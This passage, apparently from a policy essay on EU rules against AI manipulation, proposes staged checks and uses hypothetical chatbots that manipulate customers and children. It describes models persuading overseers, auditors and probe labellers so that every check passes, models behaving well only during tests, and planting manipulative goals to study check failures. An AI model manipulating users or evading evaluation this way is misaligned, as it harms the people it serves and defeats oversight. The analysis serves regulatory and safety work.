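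where *c* is the 10% of systems that defeat every check and *q* is the 20% that each check misses. A fourth check of the same quality would have cut the independent figure from 0.8% to 0.16%. With the common cause, it leaves the total at just over 10%.

Persuasive skill could be such a cause, because each check may depend on people the system can influence. For example, the photo-editing company's chatbot might learn to present its deadline as a kindness to busy customers.

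- Customers who answer a survey a week later agree that the reminder was helpful, so the effect check finds nothing wrong.
- The overseers who score replies during training also find it considerate and give it high marks. Auditors read the scoring rules and see a reward for good customer care.
- Researchers who label sample conversations to train a probe mark the pitch as honest, and the probe learns to let similar pitches pass.

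The same pitch would have persuaded three groups of people, but a regulator would see three clean results and might take them as strong confirmation of one another. Adding a panel of outside experts might not help, because the conversations they read might persuade them too.

This is the best argument that combined criteria will fail against superhuman persuaders, but it doesn't apply to all evidence. Billing records show what customers bought, whatever they now think of the purchase. Evaluators can check how a company weighted its rewards without reading any of the chatbot's messages. They can also replay a conversation with a customer who ignores deadlines and have software count how often the deadline appears.

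People still have to decide what these facts mean. They can reduce the chatbot's influence on that decision by setting the standard before anyone talks to it, for example by agreeing that a rise in cancelled subscriptions above a certain size will count as a failure. A combined rule is much stronger if at least one of its checks works this way. The protection is incomplete because the officials who set the standard may already have used persuasive AI for years.

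### A target for each stage

Regulators could apply each target at the stage where evidence for it is easiest to get, rather than applying them all to a finished product.

| Stage | Target | Main evidence | What the company can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Incentives | Rewards, their weights and the training data | The reward, before release |
| Testing | Intent and conduct | Replays with one fact changed, and counts of manipulative tactics | The model, or the decision to release it |
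| After release | Effects | Randomised comparisons, cancellations and complaints | The product, or whether it stays on sale |

An incentive is easiest to remove before a company builds a product around it. Testing comes next because evaluators can restart the same model hundreds of times without putting customers at risk. Some effects appear only after release, when many people use a system for months in daily life.

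Results from one stage can also guide the next. If the photo-editing company rewards its chatbot for upgrades, the testers know to look for sales pressure. They might find that the chatbot mentions the deadline mostly to hesitant customers. After release, the company could leave the deadline out for a random half of those customers and compare how many in each half cancel within three months. If the deadline caused many regretted purchases, the company would have a reason to revisit the reward.

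Assigning targets to different stages makes false alarms less harmful. A false alarm during training may lead to a week of further tests, while one after release could take a useful product off the market. Regulators could therefore act early on when any one criterion is met, and require more evidence before imposing severe penalties later.

EU law already has parts of this arrangement. The European Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against manipulation before release, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority afterwards. The Act largely leaves out training, because it does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This exemption is useful, since researchers could hardly study manipulation without building manipulative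 systems, but it means the ban can address a bad training incentive only through the system a company eventually releases.

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, has the same gap. According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), it would require providers of chatbots accessible to minors to avoid designs "likely to create emotional dependencies", assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards. However, it does not expressly address model training, which can produce the agreeable, human-like behaviour that children become attached to.

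Roeingh's example shows why monitoring after release is necessary. A companion chatbot remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child that it missed them and promises always to be there. None of these messages looks harmful alone, but over months they may draw the child away from other people. The chatbot would probably pass a test of single conversations. But the proposal exempts micro and small enterprises from monitoring after release, so a small company could skip the stage most likely to reveal the problem.

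### Objections to layered rules

Dividing the work among stages can leave nobody responsible for the result. Suppose the photo-editing company buys its model from an AI laboratory. The laboratory never rewarded the model for sales, and its tests found no manipulation. The company wrote the instructions to promote the £45 plan and can see who cancels, but knows nothing about the model's training. Each can present a clean record for its own part. Under the guidelines, each business should take the measures it is best placed to take. This is sensible, but it doesn't make either business responsible for noticing when the model and the instructions together produce manipulation.

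A law could make the company that offers the chatbot to customers responsible for the complete record, and give it a right to the laboratory's reward and test results. The laboratory would remain liable for false or missing information. Passing one stage should give no protection at the next, because a model that passed its tests may still harm people after release.

Layered rules may also be easy to satisfy on paper. The guidelines encourage companies to disclose how their systems work, comply with related laws and follow industry standards, and they treat these steps as a sign that a practice isn't manipulative. The photo-editing company could do all of this without changing its pitch. *Manipulation and the AI Act* cites growing evidence that telling people they are talking to an AI can even deepen their trust in it.

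An open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament raises the same worry about other parts of the Act. As summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the letter argues that the most demanding obligations on frontier AI rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. For manipulation, a regulator could rerun a random sample of a company's own tests, and could choose test scenarios after the company has submitted its final model. A model might still recognise the tests and behave well only during them. The guidelines list this as an example of a deceptive technique, so it could count towards a violation if significant harm was likely.

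The third objection is that the stages may share one weakness. If the overseers who approved the chatbot's replies also design its release tests, their mistaken idea of good customer care will affect both, and a satisfaction survey after release may repeat the error. Using different people at each stage helps only if the chatbot can't persuade all of them. At least one check at each stage should therefore use evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to the chatbot's messages. Some people would go further and say that no criterion is enough beyond a certain level of persuasiveness, so society must limit people's exposure to such systems.

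To measure how often the checks fail together, researchers could train 50 models with planted manipulative goals, put each through all three checks and count how many escape every one. If each check misses 20% of the models and the failures are independent, the expected number of escapes is 0.4. If a common cause defeats all three checks in 10% of cases, the expected number is about 5, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.5%. The planted models would need to be about as persuasive as the system under review, because weaker models might fail to persuade the people the checks depend on.
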